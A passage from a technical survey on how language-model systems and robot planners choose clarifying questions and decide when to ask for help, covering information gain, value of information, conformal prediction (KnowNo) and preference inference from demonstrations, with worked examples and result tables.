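| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 32 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Calculating which question is most informative helped GPT-4o-mini less than GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini had less room to improve, but helped it more on APPS. Kobalczyk and colleagues observe that more capable models benefit less, but the APPS result doesn't fit that pattern, so the table gives no good reason to expect the benefit to vanish as models improve.

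Some of these gains come from removing buggy programs rather than from learning what the user meant. The system discards any program that contradicts an answer, whether the program has an ordinary bug or is based on a misreading of the request. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems may have been clear but too hard for the model. The answers also came from a correct reference program instead of a real user, so they were never wrong.

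### BED-LLM: allowing for uncertain answers

An even-split score assumes that each solution implies one definite answer. This holds for programs, but not for people's tastes. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a film recommendation system that could ask users for their favourite ice cream flavour. Favourite flavours vary widely, so the question seems to divide the possible users well. But someone's taste in films doesn't help predict their favourite flavour, so the answer wouldn't help the system recommend films.

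Their method, BED-LLM, avoids this by calculating expected information gain as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would be expected to have if the model knew the target. In an example from 20 Questions, the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question. But the entropy would still be 0.88 bits if the model knew who he was, so the expected gain is only 0.01 bits. For "Is he European?", the entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.17, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits.

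At each turn of the game, the model writes a varied list of about 15 candidates. The system checks each candidate against the whole conversation and removes it if the model gives any recorded answer less than a 20% chance of being true of that candidate. The system weights the remaining candidates equally. The model then proposes 15 questions, and the system reads off the probability the model assigns to "yes" for each pair of question and candidate, which is all the formula needs.

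The two forms of expected information gain are mathematically equal, but they perform very differently with a language model. The form with entropies over θ requires the model's uncertainty about complete names or descriptions, which is slow to compute and often meaningless. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, playing 100 games with this form took 41 hours and identified 68% of the animals. The form that uses answers took two and a half hours and identified 95%.

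Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on three sets of 100 targets, with up to 20 questions per game. The questioner never saw the list of targets. These are the percentages that GPT-4o identified:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Model picks from the sampled questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
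| Even split | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM without the check on candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

BED-LLM came first in all 18 combinations of model and target set, averaging about 40 percentage points more than prompting and 15 more than the even split. The check on candidates was as important as the formula. Without it, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than with a plain prompt, presumably because it chose questions to separate candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out.

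A test on film preferences is closer than the guessing games to the problem of finding out what matters to a user. Choudhury and colleagues had a model write 200 descriptions of people's tastes from real film ratings. Another model played each person, answering five multiple-choice questions and then rating ten recommendations. No real people took part in this test or in the guessing games. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from prompting, though by less than in the guessing games. A version that left out the second term did no better than prompting, as the ice-cream example would predict.

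The one independent trial of BED-LLM among later papers was less favourable. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) reimplemented BED-LLM to compare it with a model they had trained to ask informative questions. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, BED-LLM beat the trained model at guessing plants but did worse than plain prompting at guessing animals. It also took 25 to 36 times as long as prompting, compared with under six times in Choudhury and colleagues' own timing. Different scoring may explain some of the discrepancy, since Hartmann and colleagues required the model to name the target during the game, while Choudhury and colleagues also checked its best guess after each turn. Still, the result suggests that BED-LLM's performance depends heavily on the model and the implementation.

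Other systems estimate each question's gain by comparing final answers instead of using a list of candidates. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's request, groups the answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. It repeats this with a simulated reply to each possible question and selects the question that makes the answers agree most.

The models Choudhury and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and those Kobalczyk and colleagues tested are at least as old. Current models may well ask better questions when prompted, so the gap between prompting and calculation in these tables is a poor guide to the gap today.

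### Wrong answers and missing candidates

Eliminating candidates is risky when people make mistakes, because a wrong answer removes the right interpretation and leaves later questions to choose among the wrong ones. In the example with eight interpretations, a user who answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of conversations, the system confidently settles on a wrong interpretation.

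Kobalczyk and colleagues treat mistakes and replies of "I don't know" as random noise and leave them out of the calculation. They suggest penalising questions whose answers are likely to be uncertain, which is in effect what BED-LLM does. But BED-LLM relies on the language model's own estimate of that uncertainty, and its 20% cut-off can still remove the right candidate if the user interprets a question unusually. OPEN is less likely to rule out a candidate permanently. In the worked example, the user had only a 27% chance of picking the science article under candidate 3, but that candidate kept a probability of 0.16 and could recover if later answers favoured it.

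The calculation also depends on varied candidates. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted the conversation so far, and the replies clustered on a handful of people such as Vincent van Gogh. A question chosen to divide that sample might ask about post-impressionism. Candidates vary more when the model writes them all in one list, where it can avoid repeating itself, or when the prompt asks for variety. Kobalczyk and colleagues measured how much a fixed set of 330 questions would reveal on average about a sample of ten animals. The figure rose from 0.46 to 0.57 when the prompt asked for a diverse selection, but with 30 animals it rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

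A small, varied sample can be enough. In one of Choudhury and colleagues' games, five questions ranked in the same order with ten candidates as with 85. Kobalczyk and colleagues' system chose questions using 20 animals, and those questions narrowed down a separate list of 500 faster than prompted questions did.

Sampling more candidates may not expose an assumption they all share, though. Suppose all twenty programs assume the list contains only numbers, and would fail if it contained words. Asking whether the list might contain words then scores zero, because all twenty programs imply the same answer.

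### Looking only one question ahead

These methods choose the question with the largest immediate gain, which isn't always the best one to ask first. For example, a robot might have to place a cup on the side of the user's dominant hand without knowing whether the user is left- or right-handed, or whether they will sit facing the door or the window. If all four combinations are equally likely, learning only the user's handedness or only the direction they will face leaves both sides of the table equally probable. Each question alone gains 0 bits about where to put the cup, but together they gain 1 bit, which is enough to determine the side. A system that looks only one step ahead would choose a question that gains 0.1 bits over either of them.

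Planning several questions ahead solves this, but the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. *Project Hermes* (2026), which questions people to check health predictions from wearable devices, used synthetic data to compare planning three questions ahead with choosing one at a time. Choosing one at a time achieved 94% of the information gain and took one or two seconds instead of more than thirty. The questions came from a fixed medical list, so the figure may not carry over to questions that a model writes freely. It still suggests that choosing one question at a time is a smaller problem than bad candidate questions or unreliable answers.

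### Information that doesn't change the decision

Information gain measures how much the system learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. In the earlier example of the coffee robot in the new room, the direct path scores 9 for user A and 10 for user B, and the detour scores 7 and 13. If the robot considers A and B equally likely, its best choice without asking is the detour, which averages 10 compared with 9.5 for the direct path. If it asks whether the laptop matters, it can take the direct path for A and score 9, or the detour for B and score 13. This averages 11, so asking raises the expected score by 1 point.

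Suppose there is also an apple on the table, the user is equally likely to care about it or not, and both paths pass it at the same distance. Asking about the apple gains 1 bit, as much as asking about the laptop. But it is worth 0 points, because the robot will take the detour whatever the answer is.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

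VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(beliefs after y) − V(beliefs now)

where V is the expected score of the best available action. The language model estimates the probabilities and simulates the user's replies, much as in BED-LLM, but the system also needs a score for every combination of action and possible user. That is easy to supply in a game and much harder for an open-ended request. There is also a case for information gain when the system will use what it learns for many later tasks. The apple may well be in the way tomorrow, and nobody can calculate the value of an answer for a room the robot hasn't seen.

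Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. The alternatives either asked a fixed number of questions or stopped when the model was confident enough, so the result is only weak evidence about how the method compares with choosing questions by information gain. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to compare choosing by value with choosing by information gain. They report that choosing by value achieved more with fewer questions, both in answering ambiguous questions and in planning household tasks. In the household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about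 a fifth as many questions.

The value of an answer also depends on whether the system can use it. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measures how much better an agent does after a particular clarification than when it is left to continue and ask its own questions, if any. The researchers repeat the measurement during training, because an agent that gets better at using answers may need different ones.

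## Deciding whether to ask: uncertainty and requests for help in robot planning

Even the best available question may not be worth the user's time. The system therefore asks only when the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds a penalty for taking that time. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to stop asking, because it can always ignore an answer, and so asking would never lower its expected score.

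### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a robot's best guess is right with probability 0.7, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and an answer would settle the matter. Asking raises the expected score from 0.7 to 1, so the robot should ask if the question costs less than 0.3. If its best guess is right with probability 0.95, it should ask only if the question costs less than 0.05. For a guess that is right with probability p, a success worth U and a question that costs c, the robot should ask when

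(1 − p)·U > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/U

When the stakes never change, this is equivalent to a confidence threshold, which many systems use. A single threshold fails when the stakes vary. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 0.9 if success is worth 1, but below 0.99 if success is worth 10. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of case by mixing an animal guessing game, worth 1 point per correct answer, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. Their method subtracts the penalty from each question's value of information and stops asking when no question's value exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, while the best hand-tuned confidence threshold they found scored 11.49.

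The simple rule assumes that the user always answers correctly. If there are two options and the user picks the right one 90% of the time, the value of asking depends on how reliable the robot's own guess is. When that guess has a 70% chance of being right, asking raises the robot's chance of choosing correctly to 90%. When it has a 95% chance of being right, asking doesn't help, because the robot should keep its guess even if the user disagrees.

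It also assumes that the robot has only one chance, but often the user can see the result and correct it. Suppose asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1 and needing a correction lowers it by 0.2. Asking first gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Acting first gives 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, so the robot should act and let the user object. This works when the mistake is easy to undo, such as putting a cup on the wrong side of the table, but not when it can do damage before the user objects, such as running a microwave with a metal bowl inside.

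Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in their calculation. In their test on ambiguous questions, when the simulated user couldn't correct the answer, a method that kept asking until its entropy fell below a threshold was about as accurate as theirs. But with GPT-5.4-mini, the methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a comparison using a smaller model, allowing corrections led their system to ask fewer questions and to need fewer clarifications in total (questions plus corrections), while every other method needed more.

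Models that reasoned freely about whether to ask a question rarely asked one, and their answers were less accurate as a result. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of to work out what the user meant. If so, better reasoning alone won't make a system ask when it should.

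In the household cooking tasks, the system satisfied about as many preferences as a robot that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions, even without example users to learn from. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. With so small a penalty, the system presumably stopped asking because further answers wouldn't have changed the plan.

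Success, failure and the user's attention are hard to quantify. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on planning problems that a conventional solver can solve exactly. An operator knows facts that the agent doesn't, and the solver computes how much worse the plan could turn out if each fact stayed unknown. Some of the facts are decoys that leave the best plan unchanged. This gives an objective measure of whether a question was worth asking, but such a solver is rarely available for tasks in a real kitchen.

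### KnowNo: a threshold from past cases

KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues describe, needs no prices. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the system works out how uncertain the robot has to be before it asks. The procedure at each decision is:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different actions the robot could take next, labelled A to D.
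2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here", which offers a partial escape when the model has missed the right action.
3. The model reads all five options and predicts the letter of the correct one. The probabilities it gives the five letters, rescaled to add up to 1, are the options' scores.
4. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. These options are the prediction set.
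5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Choosing a letter takes a single prediction, which avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences. A model gives long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, and it divides its probability among different wordings of the same plan, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it".

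The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into sets with a known chance of containing the right answer. The method requires calibration cases, past situations for which someone has recorded the correct option. For each case, the program computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's score for the correct option.

With N calibration cases and an error target of ε, the program sorts the nonconformity scores and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called q̂, and the threshold is 1 − q̂. For 19 cases and a 15% error target, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. Here are 19 invented scores in order:

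0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83, 0.94

The 17th smallest is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. In the earlier example of the plastic and metal bowls, the model might give the options these scores, which are also invented:

| Option | Score | 85% target (threshold 0.30) | 95% target (threshold 0.06) |
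|---|---|---|---|
| A: plastic bowl in microwave | 0.48 | kept | kept |
| B: metal bowl in microwave | 0.36 | kept | kept |
| C: both bowls in microwave | 0.08 | dropped | kept |
| D: plastic bowl in sink | 0.03 | dropped | dropped |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.05 | dropped | dropped |

With the 85% target, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the instruction had been "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", option A might have scored 0.91, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The 95% target uses the 19th score, 0.94, which lowers the threshold to 0.06 and adds a pointless third option to the question. A 96% target would require a 20th score, but there are only 19, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

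The threshold applies to each option separately, so if one option scored 0.55 and none of the others reached 0.30, the robot would act without asking. KnowNo doesn't treat the model's scores as accurate probabilities, because language models are often overconfident or underconfident. If it did, the 45% chance of error in this example would justify almost any question. Instead, it uses the calibration cases to determine how low the right option's score tends to fall.

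### What the guarantee promises

The basic guarantee is

P(the correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

and the reason is short. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are in order. It therefore has at least a 17 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 17th smallest calibration score. Whenever that happens, the correct option scores at least 0.30 and is in the set. The argument never mentions how good the model is.

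This probability averages over the choice of calibration cases as well as the new situation, so the threshold from a particular set of 19 cases may cover fewer new situations than intended. For about one set in a hundred, it would cover 63% or fewer. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 cases and aim for roughly 89% coverage when the user's target is 85%. They guarantee that, with 99% probability over the sampling of the calibration set, the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks. Tasks on which it asks for help count as completed.

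The guarantee applies to the average across all tasks, not to each kind of task. A robot could include the correct option for 95% of clear requests and 45% of ambiguous ones, and still reach 85% overall if four in five requests were clear. All failures also count equally, whether the robot opens the wrong drawer or microwaves a metal bowl.

Ren and colleagues also prove that if the model's scores are the true probabilities, no other method with the same guarantee has smaller prediction sets on average. But smaller sets may not mean fewer interruptions. For example, two sets of two options have the same average size as a set of one and a set of three, but they lead to two interruptions instead of one. A method that maximised the number of single-option sets might interrupt users less often, which the researchers leave to future work.

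### Several steps and several right answers

A robot that sorts a table of food makes one decision after another. With an independent 85% chance of being right at each of five steps, it would get all five right 44% of the time. The simple argument about ranks also no longer holds, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did at the previous step.

KnowNo solves this by treating a whole task as one calibration case. It scores the task by the lowest score the model gave to any action in the correct sequence. If the correct actions score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task scores 0.4, and its nonconformity score is 0.6. KnowNo computes the threshold from these lowest scores and applies it at every step of a new task. When the lowest-scoring correct action passes the threshold, all the other correct actions pass too, so the 85% applies to the entire task.

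The robot doesn't need to know the later steps in advance. As long as the set contains the correct action, either the robot takes it or the person chooses it, and the next step resembles one from the calibration tasks. The threshold has to allow for the hardest step of each task, so it is lower and the robot asks for help more often.

Some requests have several right answers. If a person asks for a soda, a Coke and a Sprite may both be acceptable. In such cases, KnowNo calibrates with the acceptable option that has the highest score. When the robot asks for help, it lists its options in order of score, and in theory the guarantee holds only if the person picks the first acceptable one. Someone who prefers the Sprite and picks it when the Coke is higher on the list technically violates this condition.

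### The assumptions and the results

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. Future tasks have to resemble the calibration tasks, so a threshold set in one kitchen may not hold in another, or in the same kitchen after the owner's requests change. The person has to answer faithfully, which includes stopping the robot if the right action isn't among the options. The description the model reads has to include the relevant objects. And the robot has to be able to carry out the action it chooses.

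A robot may not notice that it has dropped a bowl, and *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that it then can't ask for help. The paper's system lets the user press a button to make the robot replan. Calibration also takes work. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 cases for single decisions, and four hours for longer tasks.

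The KnowNo experiments were run in 2023, mostly with Google's PaLM 2 model, so the scores are out of date. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls after instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position, such as "a few blocks". KnowNo came closest to the 85% success target across the three kinds of vagueness. Overall, it needed 10 to 24% less help than the other methods tested.

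The researchers mainly compared their method with Simple Set, which adds options from the highest score down until their total passes a chosen level. With the bowls in the table above and a level of 0.85, Simple Set would offer three options, because the two bowls total only 0.84. In the experiments with real robots, the researchers set this level so that the two methods chose correct plans equally often.

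| Experiment and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
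| Office kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

In the sorting experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The model knew only some of these preferences. Asking for help raised the success rate from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials, so the improvement reflects the person's help more than the robot's autonomy.

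The office kitchen results show how much the fourth assumption matters. KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, meeting the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The calibration covers only the choice of action, so it doesn't account for failed grasps.

The guarantee also holds with a weaker model, but the model asks for help more often. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to choose options D and E regardless of their content, and it still met the 85% success target for plans by asking for help on 86% of the tasks, compared with 67% for PaLM 2. Even a model with no relevant knowledge could satisfy the guarantee by asking every time, so the success rate means little without the rate of requests for help.

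The rate of requests for help can also be misleading. In another experiment, the robot asked for help 92% of the time, and it was right to ask because every instruction left it unclear which of two robot arms should act. A good planner should ask often when instructions are ambiguous and seldom when they are clear. GPT-3.5's extra requests were unrelated to what the users had left unsaid.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

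A model may be unsure because the request has several meanings, or because it doesn't know the answer. A clarifying question helps with the first problem but usually not the second. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) proposes IntentSim, a method that tries to measure only the first kind of uncertainty. The paper develops it for answering questions, translating sentences and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but robot planners need to make the same distinction.

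Most measures of uncertainty look at how much a model's answers vary. IntentSim looks at how much users' intentions might vary:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. It plays the user and answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing.
4. The program computes the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the ten answers as its probability.

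In one example, the user asks for a French translation of "There, on the trunk", and the model generates a question about which type of trunk the user means. Six of the ten simulated answers describe the back of a car and four describe a large storage chest, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. In another example, the user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model generates a question about whether the user means awards or nominations. Eight answers specify awards and two specify nominations, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. Asking the user is therefore more worthwhile for the translation.

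By contrast, a model with no information about a minor singer might give ten different numbers for the singer's awards. A measure based on those answers would lead the system to ask a clarifying question. But the simulated users would probably all say they meant awards won, so IntentSim would give an entropy of zero, and the system could look the number up instead of asking the user.

IntentSim ranks requests but doesn't set a cutoff for when to ask. Zhang and Choi let each system ask about a fixed share of requests, such as 10%, and measured how much of the improvement from clarifying every request it achieved. Choosing 10% of requests at random would achieve about 10% of that improvement. With the same share, IntentSim achieved between 6% and 24% in six combinations of task and model, with an average of about 14%. Zhang and Choi write in the paper's summary that IntentSim doubles the gain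 over random choice, but it did so in only one of the six combinations. They also measured how well each method identifies the requests that benefit from clarification. IntentSim scored only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, though this was the best score of four methods in four of the six combinations.

The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, which were poor at playing users and at using the answers. Current models might do much better, so the idea is more relevant now than the reported results. Its weak point is the single question in step 1, because the simulated users can only disagree about what that question covers. If the model had asked whether the translation should be formal, the two kinds of trunk might never have come up. IntentSim also doesn't account for the stakes, so it would rank a request to delete a file and a request to name one equally if they were equally ambiguous.

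### Robot planners after KnowNo

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva et al., 2025) tests whether a planner asks for help at the right times, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ by a detail. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into a mug, and both a ceramic mug and a glass one are available. The first version of the task specifies "a ceramic mug" and the second just "a mug". A good planner should ask only about the second.

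The right response also depends on what information is missing. The choice of mug is a matter of preference, so the robot should always ask. If the instruction is to toast bread and doesn't mention the toaster, the robot should work that out itself, and it should usually be able to pick a microwave-safe plate without asking too. People don't expect a cook to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and Ivanova and colleagues argue that someone who wants them unwashed is responsible for saying so. They are more tolerant of obvious questions about safety, since a wrong guess can hurt someone. Preferences account for 42% of the pairs, common sense for 42.5% and safety for 15.5%.

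Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other methods that use conformal prediction, LAP and LofreeCP. LAP multiplies the model's score for each action by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe. LofreeCP doesn't need the model's probabilities. All three methods struggled, with models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4. The researchers conclude that a model's probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, but bad scores lead the robot to ask about the wrong tasks. They also cite earlier research that found clarifications in about 11% of exchanges where one person instructs another. KnowNo's robots asked far more often, although their tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

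One remedy is to have the model reason about the options before it scores them. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) build a collection of worked examples. For each of 400 training tasks, a person marks the valid actions and the model explains why they are valid. For a new instruction, the program finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task and scores its options, and conformal prediction sets the threshold as before. In their tests, about 100 worked examples were enough for satisfactory results.

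They also introduced measures that show whether a robot asks at the right time. The over-asking rate is the share of clear tasks on which the robot asks. The overstepping rate is the share of its unaided decisions that are wrong. The exact-set rate shows how often the prediction set contains all the valid options and nothing else. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that emphasised safety, with a target of 85% for the two conformal methods:

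| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-asking | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overstepping | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exact sets | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked unnecessary questions on half of the clear tasks, and the added reasoning nearly eliminated these. Overstepping, the share of unaided actions that were wrong, fell from 35.3% with KnowNo to 21.6% with the introspective planner. But the introspective planner also acted alone more often, on 37% of tasks compared with 22.5%, so both planners made unaided mistakes on about 8% of all tasks.

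In the version shown in the last column, the model reasons and then lists the options it considers valid, with no threshold and no guarantee. It did better than the conformal version on every measure of accuracy and asked only slightly more often. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee. For tasks like the ones they tested, there seems to be little reason to choose the guarantee. The guarantee is more attractive when a user needs to set the error rate in advance, or when nobody has checked how reliable the model's own lists are.

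They suggest that part of the reason may be that KnowNo's scores add up to 1, as if only one option could be right, so two equally good options have to split the score. They tried a form of conformal prediction that allows for several right answers, but it produced even larger sets.

Training the model is another way to improve its scores. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained Gemma 3, a small Google model with a billion parameters, to guide a simulated agent around a grid of coloured keys, balls and boxes. At each step the agent chose one of six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Before training, the model was so confidently wrong that conformal prediction kept all six actions at every step, which gave 100% coverage but meant the agent never acted without help.

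Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. Wang and colleagues add a penalty that applies only once the correct action is in the prediction set. The penalty grows as the highest-scoring wrong action rises further above the threshold for entering the set. The model therefore learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude wrong ones. Because the threshold depends on the model, Wang and colleagues recalculate it at intervals during training.

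With a 95% target, ordinary training cut requests for help from every step to 12.7% of steps, and the penalty cut them to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions the agent finished without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Its benefit depended on the target. At 85%, it raised the share of unaided missions from 76.3% to 92.2%, but at 96% only from 37.8% to 38.3%.

They also tried 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, including traffic cones and fire hydrants, without recalibrating. Requests for help fell from 11.7% of steps to 6.0%, and the agent completed 98.1% of the missions. The guarantee didn't cover these missions, because they came from a different source than the calibration cases. The result is encouraging, but the change was mild, since the agent still chose among the same six actions for the same four types of mission.

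These requests for help also differ greatly from questions about what someone wants. A mission such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" states the goal almost completely, and the agent asks the user whether to turn left or go forward because it can't work that out. Better training should eliminate such questions, but a robot can't learn from training which mug its owner prefers unless it has some record of the owner's habits.

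The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists further variations, including a planner by Seo and colleagues that revises its plans against explicit assumptions. In 2024, Lidard and colleagues extended KnowNo to consider the risk of choosing the wrong action. A simpler way to account for this risk would be to calibrate a stricter threshold for microwaves than for drawers, but each threshold would need its own set of labelled cases.

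Even a well-calibrated planner can give users a choice that they can check only against their own wishes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses KnowNo as its example of a system that has no independent way to verify a decision, because nothing in the kitchen shows which bowl the user meant. A simulator could test whether the plastic bowl would melt, but someone would need to check its predictions against real bowls before relying on them.

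## Finding features that demonstrations leave open

A person who demonstrates a task also gives the robot evidence about which question to ask. The robot can look for a change in the person's behaviour that the instruction doesn't explain, or for a feature whose value varied between demonstrations.

### A change the instruction doesn't explain

Suppose a user demonstrates the instruction "throw away the can" by steering a robot to a bin. The user takes the robot straight over a shirt on the floor in one room, but around a drill in another. The instruction mentions neither object, so the user probably had a reason they didn't state. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model guesses the reason and, if the guess is too uncertain, the robot asks the user.

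An abstraction here is a simplified picture of the scene that keeps only what is relevant to the task. A robot that learns from this picture is less likely to pick up incidental details. An earlier system built the picture from the instruction alone, so it would leave out both the drill and the shirt. The newer method adds the user's unstated preference:

1. The program compares pairs of demonstrations. It looks for two paths that differ by more than a set distance, although the instruction alone gives the same simplified picture for both scenes.
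2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes share, a list of how they differ, and a note that the user took different paths. It writes several preferences that could explain the change and gives each a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. The program computes the entropy of these probabilities. If it is below a threshold, the program adopts the likeliest preference. Otherwise the robot asks the user to state the preference in their own words.
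4. GPT-4 goes through the possible object types and colours one by one and judges whether each is relevant, given the instruction and the preference. The program blanks out the rest of the image, and the robot learns to imitate the demonstrations from what remains.

The last step lets the robot apply the preference to objects that weren't in any demonstration. Peng and colleagues tried this on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. After demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, Spot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. Most failures happened because the vision software detected an object but couldn't name it.

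### When the guess is too uncertain

Peng and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 1.0, which is a coin toss between two preferences if they measured entropy in bits. In this invented example, GPT-4 has proposed three explanations for the detour around the drill:

| Possible preference | Probability | Laptop | Trousers | Wooden block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid electronics | 0.5 | go around | cross | cross |
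| Avoid hard objects | 0.3 | go around | cross | go around |
| Avoid expensive objects | 0.2 | go around | cross | cross |

The entropy is 1.49 bits, so the robot asks. But the answer affects its path only if the next room has a wooden block on the floor. If the room contains only a laptop and some trousers, all three preferences lead to the same path.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses a stopping rule that avoids this problem. A language model proposes several preferences that all fit two demonstrations of putting groceries in a fridge. The system then asks yes-or-no questions until it has a plan that would be nearly the best under every preference that is still likely. It found the right preference in 58% of 100 test cases and asked 2.15 questions on average, though a language model played the user.

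The entropy threshold also depends on GPT-4 stating sensible probabilities. To check this, Peng and colleagues compared nine scenarios in which most people would want the same thing, such as avoiding a hot stove, with three that depended on personal taste, such as picking up a favourite food. Entropy was significantly higher for the personal ones (p = 0.005). But they chose the threshold after seeing these results, and then used the same three kinds of preference in their user study. Nobody has shown that a threshold of 1.0 would separate the two groups in a new set of tasks.

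### Nine preferences the robot had to guess

The nine scenarios also tested GPT-4's guesses when it asked the user no questions. A simulated robot arm had to pick something up, put something down or sweep something across a table. Each task had three hidden preferences. For example, when sweeping food into a sink, the arm might have to avoid hot objects or sharp ones.

For each scenario, the researchers generated 20 demonstrations, half of them with the deciding feature present. They trained the robot on only part of the range the preference covered, such as red tomatoes but not dark red ones, and tested it on the full range. They compared it with a robot that learned from complete images and with one that used the abstraction based on the instruction alone.

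The new method tended to succeed more often than both alternatives, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. With nine tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results on average, so four is good evidence that the guesses helped in some scenarios, but not that they helped in all of them. Each trained robot faced only five test scenes, and the results varied a lot. The researchers also wrote the list of correct objects for each preference, so GPT-4 scored better when its guesses matched their idea of what people usually want.

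Models have since become much better at this kind of inference. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, gave models three demonstrations of household tasks and a new, vague instruction, then asked which preference applied. These are the percentages of preferences that each model named correctly:

| Model and input | Type of preference | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
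| GPT-5.5, written action logs | how to handle or where to put things | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5, written action logs | order of tasks | 78 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | how to handle or where to put things | 63 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | order of tasks | 52 | 14 |

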